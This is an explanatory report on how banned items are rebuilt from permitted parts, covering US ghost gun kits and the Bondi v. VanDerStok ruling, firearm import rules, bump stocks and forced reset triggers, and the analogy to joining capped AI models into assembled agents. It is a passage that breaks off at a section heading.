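# Rebuilding banned items from permitted parts: firearms, chemical precursors, dual-use exports and assembled AI

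## How can a banned thing be rebuilt from permitted parts?

Component-based evasion means obtaining a controlled item by acquiring uncontrolled parts or inputs and completing the item oneself. It has troubled regulators of firearms, chemicals used to make illegal drugs, and exports with military uses. More recently, it has also become a concern in artificial intelligence.

In 2020 agents of the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) bought several "Buy Build Shoot" pistol kits online, advertised at $590, from the Nevada manufacturer Polymer80. The company shipped about 1,490 of these kits. According to Nevada Appeal's *Dayton firearms business raided by ATF*, which draws on an agent's affidavit, it did not ask for a date of birth, driving licence or Social Security number. Buyers only had to tick a box saying they had no felony conviction or other bar to owning a gun.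 An auto mechanic then turned one of the agents' kits into a working semi-automatic pistol in 21 minutes. A licensed dealer selling the same pistol fully assembled would have had to run a background check, and its maker would have had to give it a serial number. Some kit sellers did neither because, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), they held that a kit was not yet a "firearm" and that the law therefore did not apply to them.

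A ban has to describe what it prohibits, and some lawful goods will fall just outside any description. They may differ from the banned item by half an hour's work, a small change to a molecule, or only their smaller size. Legislators can broaden the description to cover those goods, but the ban will then restrict more harmless trade, and people can still look for goods just outside the new description.

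### The terms

The simplest sort of rule is list-based control, which covers only the items on a schedule. The United States keeps such a list for exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. Its ten categories run from nuclear materials to propulsion systems. Each category has separate groups for equipment and components, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. A component here is a part or input that goes into something larger, and it may or may not be on the list itself. Many controls also use a threshold, a number at which they begin to apply.

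Lists are useful because honest exporters can look items up, but dishonest exporters can look them up too. Officials must also keep the lists current. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* notes that the European Union amends its list periodically.

Two kinds of rule cover items that a list leaves out. A functional definition covers a thing by what it does or can be made to do, whatever its name or design. Under US regulations, for example, defence articles include anything on the munitions list and anything with "equivalent performance capabilities". A catch-all clause requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or is told, of a prohibited end use.

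A capped model is an AI model kept below a legal limit on computing power or capability. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools, planning steps or other models to work with. The scaffold can greatly affect what a model produces. In the experiments of *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), the same model produced only plans for curating data in a weak scaffold but valid working policies in a strong one.

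### Where a rule can attach

A rule can apply to the finished item, a key part, ease of conversion, a class of similar items, the buyer's purpose, or the tools or services used for assembly. These six options differ most in what an enforcer must be able to observe.

A ban on the finished item is the easiest kind to draft. To enforce it, inspectors must find the working item in a shop, at a border or in somebody's possession. That is difficult when the buyer does the last step at home, because the finished item first exists after the sale, in a place where no inspector is looking, and the seller, who has the records, never handled it.

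Controlling one key part is therefore attractive. US gun law treats the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm, and the serial number goes there. Inspectors can then concentrate on that part. ATF accepts that the law's definition of a weapon gives it no power over triggers, barrels, stocks or magazines sold alone. This approach works as long as the key part is both indispensable and hard to make. Polymer80 undermined the second condition by selling frames that a novice could complete within minutes.

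The natural response is to regulate items by how easily they can be converted. The Gun Control Act of 1968 already covered a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and in 2022 ATF issued a rule applying that idea to kits and unfinished frames. To apply this standard, the enforcer has to test how much time, skill and equipment the conversion takes, and check whether any missing parts are easy to get. The mechanic's 21 minutes are a measurement of this kind. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule against a challenge to the entire rule, and the majority compared the kit with a starter gun, which the Act names as a weapon. An unskilled person can convert a starter gun in under an hour, and the kit needed no more than that.

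The majority declined to say how much work would be too much, and compared the question to the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, held that this sort of uncertainty made the rule unconstitutionally vague, and that the rule also violated the Second Amendment. His injunction protects only the plaintiffs, so the rule still binds everyone else, as Clements (2026) reports in *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions*. A fixed limit, such as thirty minutes of work, would address the vagueness, but it would also encourage manufacturers to design kits that take slightly longer.

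Enforcing a ban on a class of similar items requires laboratory testing to identify a sample and determine whether it belongs to the class. For chemicals, the class consists of a base molecule and specified variations on it, so the ban can cover a substance that nobody has seen before. But whoever writes the ban must decide in advance how broad the class is, and a broad class will include substances with legitimate uses.

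An inspector can settle all of these questions by examining an object, but not the question of its purpose, since the same pump may serve a dairy or a weapons plant. The version of *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) that the United Kingdom retained after leaving the EU requires authorisation for an unlisted dual-use item once the Secretary of State has told the exporter that it may be intended, "in their entirety or in part", for a prohibited weapons use. The words "in part" extend the rule to components. American officials can similarly refuse an unlisted commodity bound for a military end use or for a known proliferator. To use such powers, officials need to know who the customer is and what the customer is doing, so they make checks before licensing and again after shipment. Anonymous retail sales give them very little of this information. The agents who bought the pistol kits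 did so under assumed names, with a credit card, a phone number and an email address, according to IMPO's *Authorities raid ghost gun maker*.

A rule can also restrict the tools or services used to assemble the parts, instead of the parts themselves. This is why the US export list has separate entries for production equipment, and why the EU controls brokering and technical assistance as well as goods. US law goes further and covers what Americans do anywhere in the world in connection with nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical and biological weapons. Enforcers then watch toolmakers and consultants, who are presumably fewer than buyers and easier to find. This approach doesn't work when the tools are ordinary. The ATF test, for example, used common tools and publicly available videos.

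Wherever a legislature draws the line, it must also decide whether enforcers look at each sale alone or at several together. ATF raided Polymer80 in December 2020, and the company then appears to have dropped its all-in-one kit. Other sellers kept offering its frame kit with a second kit, and the two together contained everything needed for a pistol, according to Everytown for Gun Safety and the City of New York's *Letter to ATF re Polymer80* (2022). The letter is partisan, since its signatories wanted the company to lose its licence. An inspector who opened only one of the kits would find an incomplete gun. Congress has elsewhere written definitions that cover any "combination of parts" from which a device can readily be assembled, but if the parts come from different shops, someone still has to connect the purchases.

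### A small model

Where the parts are all of one kind, simple arithmetic tells us when a cap on each of them will fail. Let each permitted part have capacity *c*, let the ban start at *T*, and suppose that combining *n* parts keeps a fraction *e* of their total capacity. The assembly passes the ban when

*n* × *c* × *e* > *T*.

With hypothetical values of *T* = 100, *c* = 60 and *e* = 0.5, a single part has a capacity of 60 and is legal. Two combined keep half of 120, which is 60, so the evader gains nothing. Three give 90, which is still legal, but four give 120, which exceeds *T*, so four permitted parts make a prohibited item.

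Suppose the legislature halves the cap to 30. Four parts then reach only 60, and the evader needs seven. If the cap is halved again, to 15, the evader needs fourteen. The lower cap only raises *n* for the evader, because the total capacity they must collect, *n* × *c*, has to exceed *T*/*e* = 200 whatever the cap is. If parts are priced by capacity, the evader pays about the same as before, but honest users of a single part have only a quarter of the capacity they had.

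A lower cap helps when something limits *n*, such as rationing, cost per part or vigilant sellers. If no one can get more than *N* parts, the ban holds for any cap up to *T*/(*N* × *e*). With *N* = 5 and *e* still at 0.5, the highest cap that works is 40. More purchases also mean more chances of detection if someone is counting them.

Holding *e* fixed is the least realistic assumption here, because coordination usually gets harder as a group grows, so *e* should fall as *n* rises. Suppose, for illustration, that *e* = 2/(*n* + 1). (Amdahl's law gives the same curve for a computing job half of which cannot be divided among processors.) With parts of 60, the combined capacity is 80, 90, 96 and 100 for two, three, four and five parts. A sixth part raises it to about 103, just past the ban. The total can never reach 2*c* on this curve, so if the cap were lowered to 50, no number of parts would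 reach the banned level. Whether a lower cap prevents assembly or only makes it more laborious therefore depends on how fast *e* falls, which probably differs between technologies.

For AI, one paper gives reasons to expect *e* to fall and another gives reasons to expect it to hold up, but these reasons are not measurements of *e*. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists several ways groups of language-model agents go wrong: they work from inconsistent pictures of the task, agree too early and so hide an error, or pass mistakes along by reusing one another's output. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that software agents have advantages over human organisations, since they can communicate at very high bandwidth and may be copies of a single model. They also think collective intelligence may grow with the number of agents, given enough computing power.

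The model fails completely when the parts differ in kind. Someone with a hundred barrels but no frame cannot build a pistol, and one frame would help them more than any number of further barrels. In an AI example from Tomašev and colleagues, one agent takes on a financial report and has a second agent search for news and company filings, a third extract the figures from them, and a fourth run code to analyse the trends. The first agent then writes up the result. Together they do something that none of them could do alone. The formula cannot represent this, because it would give four copies of the search agent the same score.

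It can also mislead because some capacities do not add up. A hundred people who can each jump one metre cannot clear a two-metre bar, so for capacities like this any cap below *T* is safe. In addition, *c* is not always a fixed property of the part. If a regulator tests a model in a poor scaffold and the buyer runs it in a good one, the buyer has more capacity than the regulator measured, even before combining anything.

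### Finishing, substituting and adding up

The formula applies to only one of three routes around a ban, and people often confuse them. In the route called finishing, the buyer starts with an item that does not yet meet the legal definition and does the remaining work. Gun kits and unfinished receivers are the standard examples. The amount of work left is what matters in these cases, and a numerical cap on the part does not affect it.

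Substitution means replacing a listed input with a similar unlisted one that serves the same purpose, and it doesn't require an unfinished item. Evaders have done this with drug precursors, the chemicals from which drugs are made. Because substitution depends on similarity, the obvious remedy is a class-based rule, which covers a whole group of similar inputs.

In adding up, someone collects units that are each complete, work as sold and are openly lawful, but whose total exceeds the limit. This happened under export controls on computers, when buyers linked machines that were each below the threshold. A broader definition of "computer" would not have helped, since nobody disputed that the machines were computers. The enforcer needs to be able to see either the total or the purpose for which someone is collecting the units.

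Some proposals would cap AI models one at a time, by computing power or by capability. But a developer can use a scaffold to join several capped models into an assembled agent, an autonomous system that may do what the cap was meant to prevent. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general intelligence may first appear in this form, spread across a group of agents none of which has it alone.

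## How did gun law come to cover unfinished receivers and parts kits?

American gun law has mostly had to deal with people finishing incomplete parts, a route that Congress helped to open in 1968. The Federal Firearms Act of 1938 had defined a firearm to include "any part or parts" of a weapon, so under a literal reading even a loose trigger was a firearm. The Gun Control Act of 1968 dropped those words and covers only the frame or receiver among the parts that every gun needs.

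Congress passed the Act shortly after the murders of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Congress had found that criminals could too easily get guns that were hard to trace, often by ordering them by mail to avoid state rules on in-person sales. The Act now requires anyone in the business of making, importing or selling firearms to have a federal licence, keep records of sales, and run a background check before handing a gun to a private buyer. Makers and importers must also put a serial number on each gun. Police who recover a gun can then find out who made it and who bought it from a dealer.

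### What the 1968 Act counts as a firearm

All these duties depend on the Act's definition of "firearm", which covers four kinds of item. The first is a weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so, including a starter gun. The second is the frame or receiver of such a weapon, the third is a silencer, and the fourth is a "destructive device" such as a grenade. The phrase "may readily be converted" appears in the clause on weapons but not in the clause on frames, and lawyers were still arguing over that difference more than fifty years later.

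Congress did not define "frame" or "receiver". The agency that became ATF defined both in a 1968 regulation as the part that houses the hammer, the bolt or breechblock, and the firing mechanism. Justice Clarence Thomas has since explained that this definition suited the Act because a gun cannot fire unless something sets off the charge and something seals the chamber, and the frame or receiver houses the parts that do this. A serial number placed there also stays with the gun when its owner changes the barrel or the stock.

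The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) describes two limits on this scheme. Only licensed businesses have to mark guns, so a person who makes a gun for personal use does not have to give it a serial number. The duty also covers only items that meet the definition of a firearm, and an unfinished receiver may not qualify. Neither limit mattered much in 1968, when the machinery, materials and designs cost too much for most people to make a reliable gun at home. Reinforced polymers and 3D printing have since made it much easier.

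Sellers began to offer what the trade calls "80 percent" receivers, also known as blanks, billets or castings. To classify one, ATF compared it with a finished receiver and judged how complete it was. The agency did not consider the templates and jigs (guides that hold a part or steer a tool) packaged with it. If ATF judged the receiver too incomplete to count as a firearm, a company could sell it without a serial number or a background check. Kits such as Polymer80's then paired such a receiver with all the other parts of a pistol.

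ATF's position was not entirely consistent. It had classified some unfinished frames as firearms since at least the early 1990s, and according to the Supreme Court's majority, some of those were no more complete than Polymer80's. Yet in a January 2021 brief defending against a lawsuit by the city of Syracuse, government lawyers argued that an unfinished frame does not become a firearm simply because someone could readily convert it. Justice Thomas later quoted that brief against the agency.

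### What the 2022 rule changed

In April 2022 ATF issued a rule that reinterpreted the existing statute. The rule counts a weapon parts kit as a firearm if the kit is designed to fire a projectile or if someone can readily complete, assemble or otherwise convert it to do so. It also counts a partially complete, disassembled or non-functional frame as a frame if someone can readily make it work. ATF thus applied the ready-conversion test to frames, although Congress had written it only into the clause on weapons.

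"Readily" means in a way that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though not necessarily the quickest or easiest way possible. ATF considers eight factors:

- the time the work takes;
- how easy it is;
- the expertise it calls for;
- the equipment it calls for;
- whether the other necessary parts are easy to get;
- the expense;
- the scope of the work, meaning how much of the item the maker has to change;
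- feasibility, meaning whether the work would damage the item or make it malfunction.

The rule sets no cut-off or weight for any of these factors, although they can conflict. A part that takes ten minutes to finish on a machine that costs as much as a house may be less "ready" than one that takes an afternoon with hand tools.

The law covers an object only once it is "clearly identifiable as an unfinished component part of a weapon", which leaves out raw castings, unformed blocks of metal and liquid polymer. Past that stage, ATF may consider the jigs, tools, instructions and marketing materials that the seller provides. In an open letter of September 2022, the agency showed photographs of two unfinished receivers, neither machined in the key areas. It treated only the one that came with a jig and drill bits as a firearm.

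ATF may consider anything the seller makes available to the buyer, so a seller can't escape the rule by shipping the jig in a separate parcel. The rule probably does less about a buyer who gets the receiver from one shop and the jig from an unconnected one.

ATF also withdrew its earlier decisions that particular unfinished receivers and kits fell outside the Act. Under the rule, a licensed dealer who takes in an unmarked homemade gun must have it marked with a serial number within seven days or before passing it on, whichever is sooner. Dealers must also keep their records indefinitely, rather than for twenty years as before. Federal law still does not require a private person who makes a gun and keeps it to mark it.

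### Bondi v. VanDerStok

Manufacturers and home gunsmiths sued before the rule took effect. Judge Reed O'Connor struck it down, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit largely agreed. It held that no kit could be a "weapon", however complete, and that no unfinished frame could be a "frame". On 26 March 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by seven votes to two.

Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion relies heavily on the idea that "weapon" is an artifact noun, a word for a thing that people make. Such words usually identify things by their intended function, and people often use them for unfinished objects when that function is obvious. A novelist may call her manuscript a novel, and someone who has just bought a table at IKEA will call it a table before assembling it. The majority thought that an ordinary speaker might likewise call Polymer80's kit a weapon, since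 it contained all the necessary parts and was named "Buy Build Shoot".

The Act supported this reading. Congress listed starter guns as weapons even though they fire blanks and have deliberately blocked barrels, so the word "weapon" must cover some objects that cannot yet shoot a bullet. The majority also used the starter gun as its standard for ready conversion, and the kit met that standard.

Gorsuch thought the plaintiffs' best argument was that Congress knew how to regulate collections of parts and had not done so here. Unlike the definitions of silencers and destructive devices, the definition of a weapon does not expressly cover a "combination of parts". Gorsuch accepted that the weapons clause was therefore narrower, but he did not think this meant it excluded every kit.

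The majority had less text to work with for frames, because that clause does not mention conversion. It again relied on artifact nouns, and it added an argument from the provision on serial numbers. Makers must put the number on the "receiver or frame" of every firearm, and firearms include silencers, which have no frame in the usual sense. The majority reasoned that Congress must have used the words loosely in that provision, and that courts should read them the same way elsewhere in the Act. Gorsuch also wrote that the plaintiffs had all but conceded the point by saying at the hearing that they did not object to ATF's older practice of regulating some unfinished frames.

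Thomas dissented, arguing that to convert a thing is to change it into something else, so an object that someone must convert into a frame is not yet a frame. The clauses on weapons, silencers and destructive devices all include wording that extends them beyond finished products. The clause on frames has none, and courts normally presume that Congress leaves words out on purpose. Thomas accepted that people speak loosely about novels and tables, but he did not think Congress drafts statutes that way. He also thought that a drill bit lying next to a piece of metal should not make the metal a receiver.

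Thomas argued that a weapon must have a working frame, which the kits lack. A dismantled rifle has one and a starter gun usually does, so neither example supported the majority's position. If any doubt remained, he would have applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Court had applied that rule in 1992 to a company that sold a pistol with a kit for turning it into a short-barrelled rifle.

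Thomas's reading is more persuasive for frames than for kits. The clause on weapons expressly covers objects that can be converted into working guns and names one, the starter gun, which he could only dismiss as an outlier. The clause on frames has no wording about conversion, which favours his reading. But that reading would also have undone decades of ATF classifications that even the plaintiffs did not contest.

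Justice Samuel Alito dissented separately on a procedural question. The majority treated the case as a facial challenge, which it took to require the plaintiffs to show that the rule conflicted with the Act on its face. The plaintiffs had argued that the Act could never cover any kit or unfinished frame, so one example that it plainly covered was enough to defeat them. Alito agreed that Polymer80's kit and frame were such examples, but he doubted that this demanding test should apply to challenges to agency regulations, and he thought the parties had never properly argued the point. He warned that virtually all such challenges would fail under the test, since even an overbroad regulation is bound to have some lawful applications.

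The ruling therefore settles little about particular products. The Court did not decide whether the Act covers kits that lack essential parts or need uncommon equipment, or frames that need much more than a few minutes' work with common tools. It also left open how much weight, if any, ATF may give to jigs, tools and instructions, so it remains unclear whether the Act covers the receiver in ATF's photograph.

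This matters to sellers because violations can lead to prison. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, acknowledged "the vagueness of the line". He was somewhat reassured that for licensing, record-keeping and serial-number offences, prosecutors must prove that the seller knew the conduct was unlawful. For background checks they need only prove that the seller knew the relevant facts, although the government told the Court that it would probably not charge somebody who was unaware of breaking the law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor was less worried, pointing out that a manufacturer in doubt can send the product to ATF and ask.

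### Where the federal rule stands

The rule has so far also survived a change of president. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of regulations that might infringe gun rights. According to an email shared by the campaign group Gun Owners of America and quoted in The Western Journal's *Trump DOJ Keeps Biden-Era Gun Rule*, a Justice Department lawyer wrote in April 2026 that the government had "decided to maintain the current definition" of frame and receiver. But ATF wrote under the heading "Frame or Receiver" in its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated on 7 May 2026, that it was still conducting legal reviews and would publish a proposal if they showed a need for changes.

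The litigation continued on constitutional grounds, which the Supreme Court had not considered. Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Motion in Case Challenging ATF’s Frame and Receiver Rule* (2026) reports that the foundation and Defense Distributed, a maker of unfinished frames and kits, asked for summary judgment in April. Judge O'Connor ruled for them on 17 August. On the Second Amendment, he held that people have a right to make and repair their own guns, and that the rule infringes it by restricting access to the necessary parts. The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026) quotes him as calling self-manufacture "common and indeed foundational" in early America.

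That history concerns people who made guns, but the rule mainly regulates businesses that sell kits and parts. O'Connor's conclusion therefore depends on treating a burden on the seller as a burden on the buyer who wants to build a gun. Eric Tirschwell of Everytown Law, which campaigns for gun control, replied that nobody has a constitutional right to buy or sell an untraceable kit without a background check. He expected the Justice Department to appeal promptly.

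The order is limited to certain parties and, as Josh C explains in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, to four Defense Distributed products: a pistol frame, a build kit, an unfinished receiver and a grip module. It also protects the foundation's current and future members, so a person can gain this protection by joining.

### What the ghost gun counts measure

Law-enforcement agencies sent about 1,600 ghost guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. The summary at the head of the opinion describes these as guns "used in crimes", but a trace request shows only that police recovered a gun and asked where it came from. They may have found it in a search or taken it from somebody who never fired it. Trace counts also don't measure the number of shootings, because police may recover several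 guns from one shooting or none at all.

Some of the rise may reflect police submitting more of these guns for tracing. The government told the Court that attempts to trace them are "almost entirely futile", and departments may at first have seen little reason to submit them. It is hard to tell from the totals how much this matters, but it seems unlikely to explain a twelvefold increase by itself. The figures also omit ghost guns that police never found.

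Both years come before the rule, so the counts help explain why ATF acted but not whether the rule worked. Counts from later years are also hard to interpret, because guns built from kits sold before 2022 will keep turning up for a long time. A fall in recoveries would not by itself show a fall in shootings, since someone who fails a background check for a kit may get an ordinary gun another way. To estimate the effect of state laws, a researcher would have to compare states with and without them and count recoveries separately from violent crimes.

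The Congressional Research Service notes that some critics consider the importance of serial numbers in tracing firearms overstated.

### Printing and milling at home

The 2022 rule relies on sellers to run background checks and put serial numbers on frames. But someone who prints a frame at home, or cuts one on a computer-controlled milling machine, may buy only the machine, raw material and perhaps a digital design. The rule excludes raw material, and the machines have many other uses. Several states have therefore tried to control the designs or the machines.

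New Jersey restricts the distribution of digital files for printing guns. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation challenged the law on constitutional grounds, but on 12 February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal of all their claims, as AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026) reports. In April the court refused to rehear the case. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the challengers petitioned the justices on 10 August. A week later the same two organisations won their Texas case about kits.

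A law on gun design files is hard to enforce because people can copy a file at no cost and send it from another state or country. *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means* (Schwaar, 2026) discusses a New York law that aims to make 3D printers themselves block guns. California, Colorado and Washington are also acting against ghost guns by restricting printers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts*. Some printer makers and online platforms already use AI to detect and remove gun designs.

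Such a filter has to infer an object's purpose from its shape. If it compares each file with a library of known designs, it is a form of list-based control and will miss designs outside the library. If it is designed to recognise gun parts in general, it will sometimes block harmless parts. Tom's Hardware reports that hobbyists fear this. Small manufacturers and open-source projects may also lack the money and staff to comply. O'Connor's order does not affect these state laws. But if higher courts accept his view that restricting access to parts burdens a right to make guns, states will find it harder to defend a rule that requires printers to block gun parts.

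### "Prohibited if assembled"

Import law treats parts differently. Federal law generally forbids importing firearms but makes exceptions, including one for guns that are "particularly suitable for or readily adaptable to sporting purposes". An importer could otherwise get around the ban by bringing in a forbidden gun in pieces, so the Act also bars any frame, receiver or barrel "which would be prohibited if assembled". ATF therefore asks what gun the part would make, regardless of how much work the assembly would take, and doesn't have to decide what counts as "readily".

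The same part may fit both importable and non-importable guns. In a letter of November 2005, ATF decided that such a barrel could enter only if the importer used it to assemble an importable gun. In practice the agency also considered where a barrel had come from and refused permits for barrels that had once belonged to non-importable guns, so it could treat two identical barrels differently.

ATF withdrew that letter in June 2025. It proposed in a May 2026 Federal Register notice to write its new approach into the regulations and extend it to frames and receivers. A part could then be imported if, at the time of import, it fit an identified sporting gun, whatever gun it had been on before. Standard AR-15 and AK receivers would qualify. The receiver of a 20 mm Lahti, an anti-tank rifle, would not, because no sporting gun uses it. ATF says it is making the change because guns have become more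 modular and parts with both sporting and non-sporting uses make up a much larger share of the market than in 2005.

When a part fits more than one gun, "prohibited if assembled" could mean prohibited in at least one of them or in all of them. If a receiver fits ten guns and nine are barred from import, a strict reading would keep the receiver out, while ATF's proposal would let it in because the tenth gun may be imported. The proposed test will stop fewer parts as guns become more modular.

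A separate provision forbids anyone to assemble imported parts into a semi-automatic rifle or a shotgun identical to one that the import ban covers. Without it, a company could take a banned rifle apart abroad, import the pieces and rebuild it in the United States. ATF's proposal keeps this provision but relies on it more. It is harder to enforce than an import ban because an importer has to apply for a permit and explain why the part qualifies, while someone assembling a rifle in a workshop doesn't have to apply to anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *ATF's Proposed Rules for Firearms Imports* (2026) notes that the federal government does not monitor whether recipients use these parts legally after delivery, and that ATF has not proposed to start.

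## What do machine gun conversion devices show about defining a weapon by its function?

Machine guns fall under the National Firearms Act of 1934, which is older and stricter than the Gun Control Act that covers ordinary guns. It requires registration and taxes for a few kinds of weapon, and its definition of a machine gun covers parts much more fully than the Gun Control Act does. Manufacturers have still sold devices that fall outside the definition but make a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. Criminals have also started using another device, which the definition plainly covers.

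### The statutory definition

ATF's *National Firearms Act Definitions* divides the definition of a machine gun into four parts. The first covers any weapon that shoots, "is designed to shoot, or can be readily restored to shoot", more than one shot automatically, without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". The word "restored" seems narrower than the Gun Control Act's "converted", since people ordinarily restore a thing only to a state it was once in. So a deactivated machine gun remains a machine gun, but a pistol made as a semi-automatic, firing one shot for each pull of the trigger, doesn't become one merely because somebody could convert it.

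The second part covers the frame or receiver of a machine gun, which counts as a machine gun by itself.

The official text on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site, sets two standards for conversion parts. A single part counts if its maker designed and intended it "solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machine gun. A combination of parts need only be designed and intended for that purpose, so a single part with a genuine second use may not count when a set would. A device that meets either standard is legally a machine gun although it cannot fire anything, even if its owner has no gun to put it on.

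The last part covers "any combination of parts from which a machinegun can be assembled", provided the parts are "in the possession or under the control of a person". The law treats someone who keeps a complete set of parts in three cupboards as having a machine gun, even if they have never assembled it. This clause doesn't contain the word "readily", so ATF doesn't need to time how long a mechanic takes to assemble the parts. It also doesn't matter whether the parts came in one box or from three unconnected shops, because the clause applies to all the parts a person has, however they were packaged. A similar clause for ordinary guns would have dealt with sellers who offered a pistol in two kits.

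If two friends each keep half of the set of parts, neither clearly possesses a machine gun under the clause unless one of them controls both halves. The clause doesn't cover a person who lacks one essential part or a shop that only ever stocks half the parts. Police also have to find the whole set and show that it makes a working gun. But the clause has no exception for people whose parts have another use, so a collector with several lawful rifles and a drawer of spares might fall within it without planning to build anything.

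### A kit with a lawful use

The Supreme Court considered parts with two uses in 1992, under a different definition in the same Act. Thompson/Center Arms made the Contender, a pistol with a 10-inch barrel, and briefly sold a kit for turning it into a rifle, with a shoulder stock and a 21-inch barrel. The Act regulated rifles with barrels under 16 inches, but not pistols or other rifles. A customer who fitted the stock and the long barrel had a lawful rifle, but fitting the stock and keeping the pistol barrel made a short-barrelled rifle, which was unlawful without registration and a $200 tax. ATF told the company that the pistol and kit together already counted as a short-barrelled rifle.

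The company won by five votes to four in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co.* (1992), though no opinion had a majority. Justice David Souter, writing for three justices, accepted that a company can "make" a regulated gun without assembling it. Packaging parts together would be enough if their only use was to build a short-barrelled rifle. But these parts had an obvious lawful use, and Souter thought the Act was unclear about that case. Because the Act carries criminal penalties, he applied the rule of lenity in the company's favour. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas agreed about lenity but found the ambiguity elsewhere in the definition. The four dissenters thought it was enough that the package held everything needed for the unlawful gun.

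Oddly, Souter's reasoning lets a seller protect a kit by including one more part. A pistol sold with only a shoulder stock would probably have counted as a short-barrelled rifle, since the two could make nothing else. Adding the 21-inch barrel made the package lawful, although the customer could still build the same unlawful gun from it.

The machine gun definition leaves less room for this because Congress wrote the combination of parts into it. The rifle definition has no such wording, so the justices had to decide how much a lawful use should count. The dispute now matters less for rifles. *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles* (Williams, 2026) reports that the department said in October it would stop broadly enforcing registration for these guns.

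### Bump stocks

A bump stock uses a rifle's recoil to knock the trigger repeatedly against the shooter's motionless finger, so the rifle fires rapidly as long as the shooter keeps pushing the barrel forward with the other hand. In December 2018, after a memorandum from President Trump, ATF issued a rule that classified rifles with these devices as machine guns. The rule defined "single function of the trigger" as "a single pull of the trigger and analogous motions", which shifted the focus from the trigger's movement to the shooter's.

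On 14 June 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Garland v. Cargill*, by six votes to three, that ATF had exceeded its authority. Thomas wrote for the majority that a "function of the trigger" is something the trigger does. In a rifle with a bump stock, the trigger must release and reset between shots, so each shot needs a new function of the trigger. The Federalist Society's *Cargill v. Garland*, which defends the ruling, contrasts this with the M16, a military rifle whose trigger does not reset between shots in automatic fire.

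The majority's second reason was that even if the rifle could fire several shots by a single function of the trigger, it would not do so "automatically", because the shooter must also maintain forward pressure with the non-trigger hand. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) explains that the Court treated this as a separate holding. Congress therefore could not bring bump stocks within the definition just by changing "function" to "pull". It would have to address "automatically" as well, or name the device.

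Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that this was "not a hard case". She argued that after one pull a shooter can "fire continuous shots without any human input beyond maintaining forward pressure" (quoted in The Trace, 2024). Justia Verdict's *Why the Supreme Court's Decision in Garland v. Cargill* (2024), which criticizes the ruling, notes that she dismissed the gun's internal workings as irrelevant because both kinds of weapon keep firing after a single pull.

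Thomas made a good argument about the trigger. A practised shooter can bump-fire an ordinary semi-automatic rifle without any device, and he wrote that a bump stock "does not alter the basic mechanics of bump firing". If a rifle counted as a machine gun because it kept firing while the shooter's finger stayed still, the definition might cover millions of ordinary rifles. The dissent is stronger on "automatically". Every machine gun needs some continuing effort from the shooter, if only to hold the trigger down, and it is hard to see why pressure from one hand should count against automatic fire when pressure from the other doesn't.

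Neither side disputed that a bump stock makes a rifle fire very fast. The ABA Journal reports that Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, acknowledged the carnage the devices had caused but wrote that Congress would have to amend the law to outlaw them.

ATF removed the bump stock language from its regulations on 6 May 2026, in a final rule published in the Federal Register (2026). It deleted the sentence naming the devices and the sentence defining "automatically" and "single function of the trigger", and will now rely on the statute and court decisions. The deleted text had not distinguished mechanical from non-mechanical bump stocks, but the Court's ruling concerned only the non-mechanical kind, so a model with its own mechanism might still count as a machine gun. ATF valued the change at about $20.5 million a year or more, based on sales of some 62,000 bump stocks at an average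 of $330. It attributed no costs to the rule, so its estimate leaves out any injuries the devices might cause.

### Forced reset triggers

A forced reset trigger pushes itself forward after each shot, so a shooter who keeps steady pressure on it fires again almost at once. ATF had treated these triggers as machine guns too. After *Cargill*, makers had a strong argument that the devices were not machine guns, because the trigger moves and resets for every shot.

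In May 2025 the Justice Department settled its litigation with the manufacturer Rare Breed Triggers and dropped its claim that the company's triggers were machine guns. The government agreed to return the triggers it had seized, and the company promised not to develop versions for pistols. That promise is hard to explain by the trigger's mechanism, which would reset in a pistol just as it does in a rifle. It makes sense only if the government was still worried about the trigger's effect. The government used a contract to get a limit that it could no longer get from the definition of a machine gun.

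Several states have their own bans on forced reset triggers, and a group of them sued over the plan to return the triggers. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Protections Against Forced Reset Trigger Returns in California* (2026), ATF agreed in April 2026 not to return thousands of the devices to states that prohibit them. Colorado's statute covers forced reset triggers as "rapid-fire devices". Webb's *Judge denies preliminary injunction to block gun control law* reports that a federal judge has refused to suspend that law while a challenge by seven plaintiffs continues. One plaintiff, an Air Force veteran who lost one hand and most of the fingers on the other in Afghanistan, relies on such a trigger to shoot.

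### Mechanism and effect

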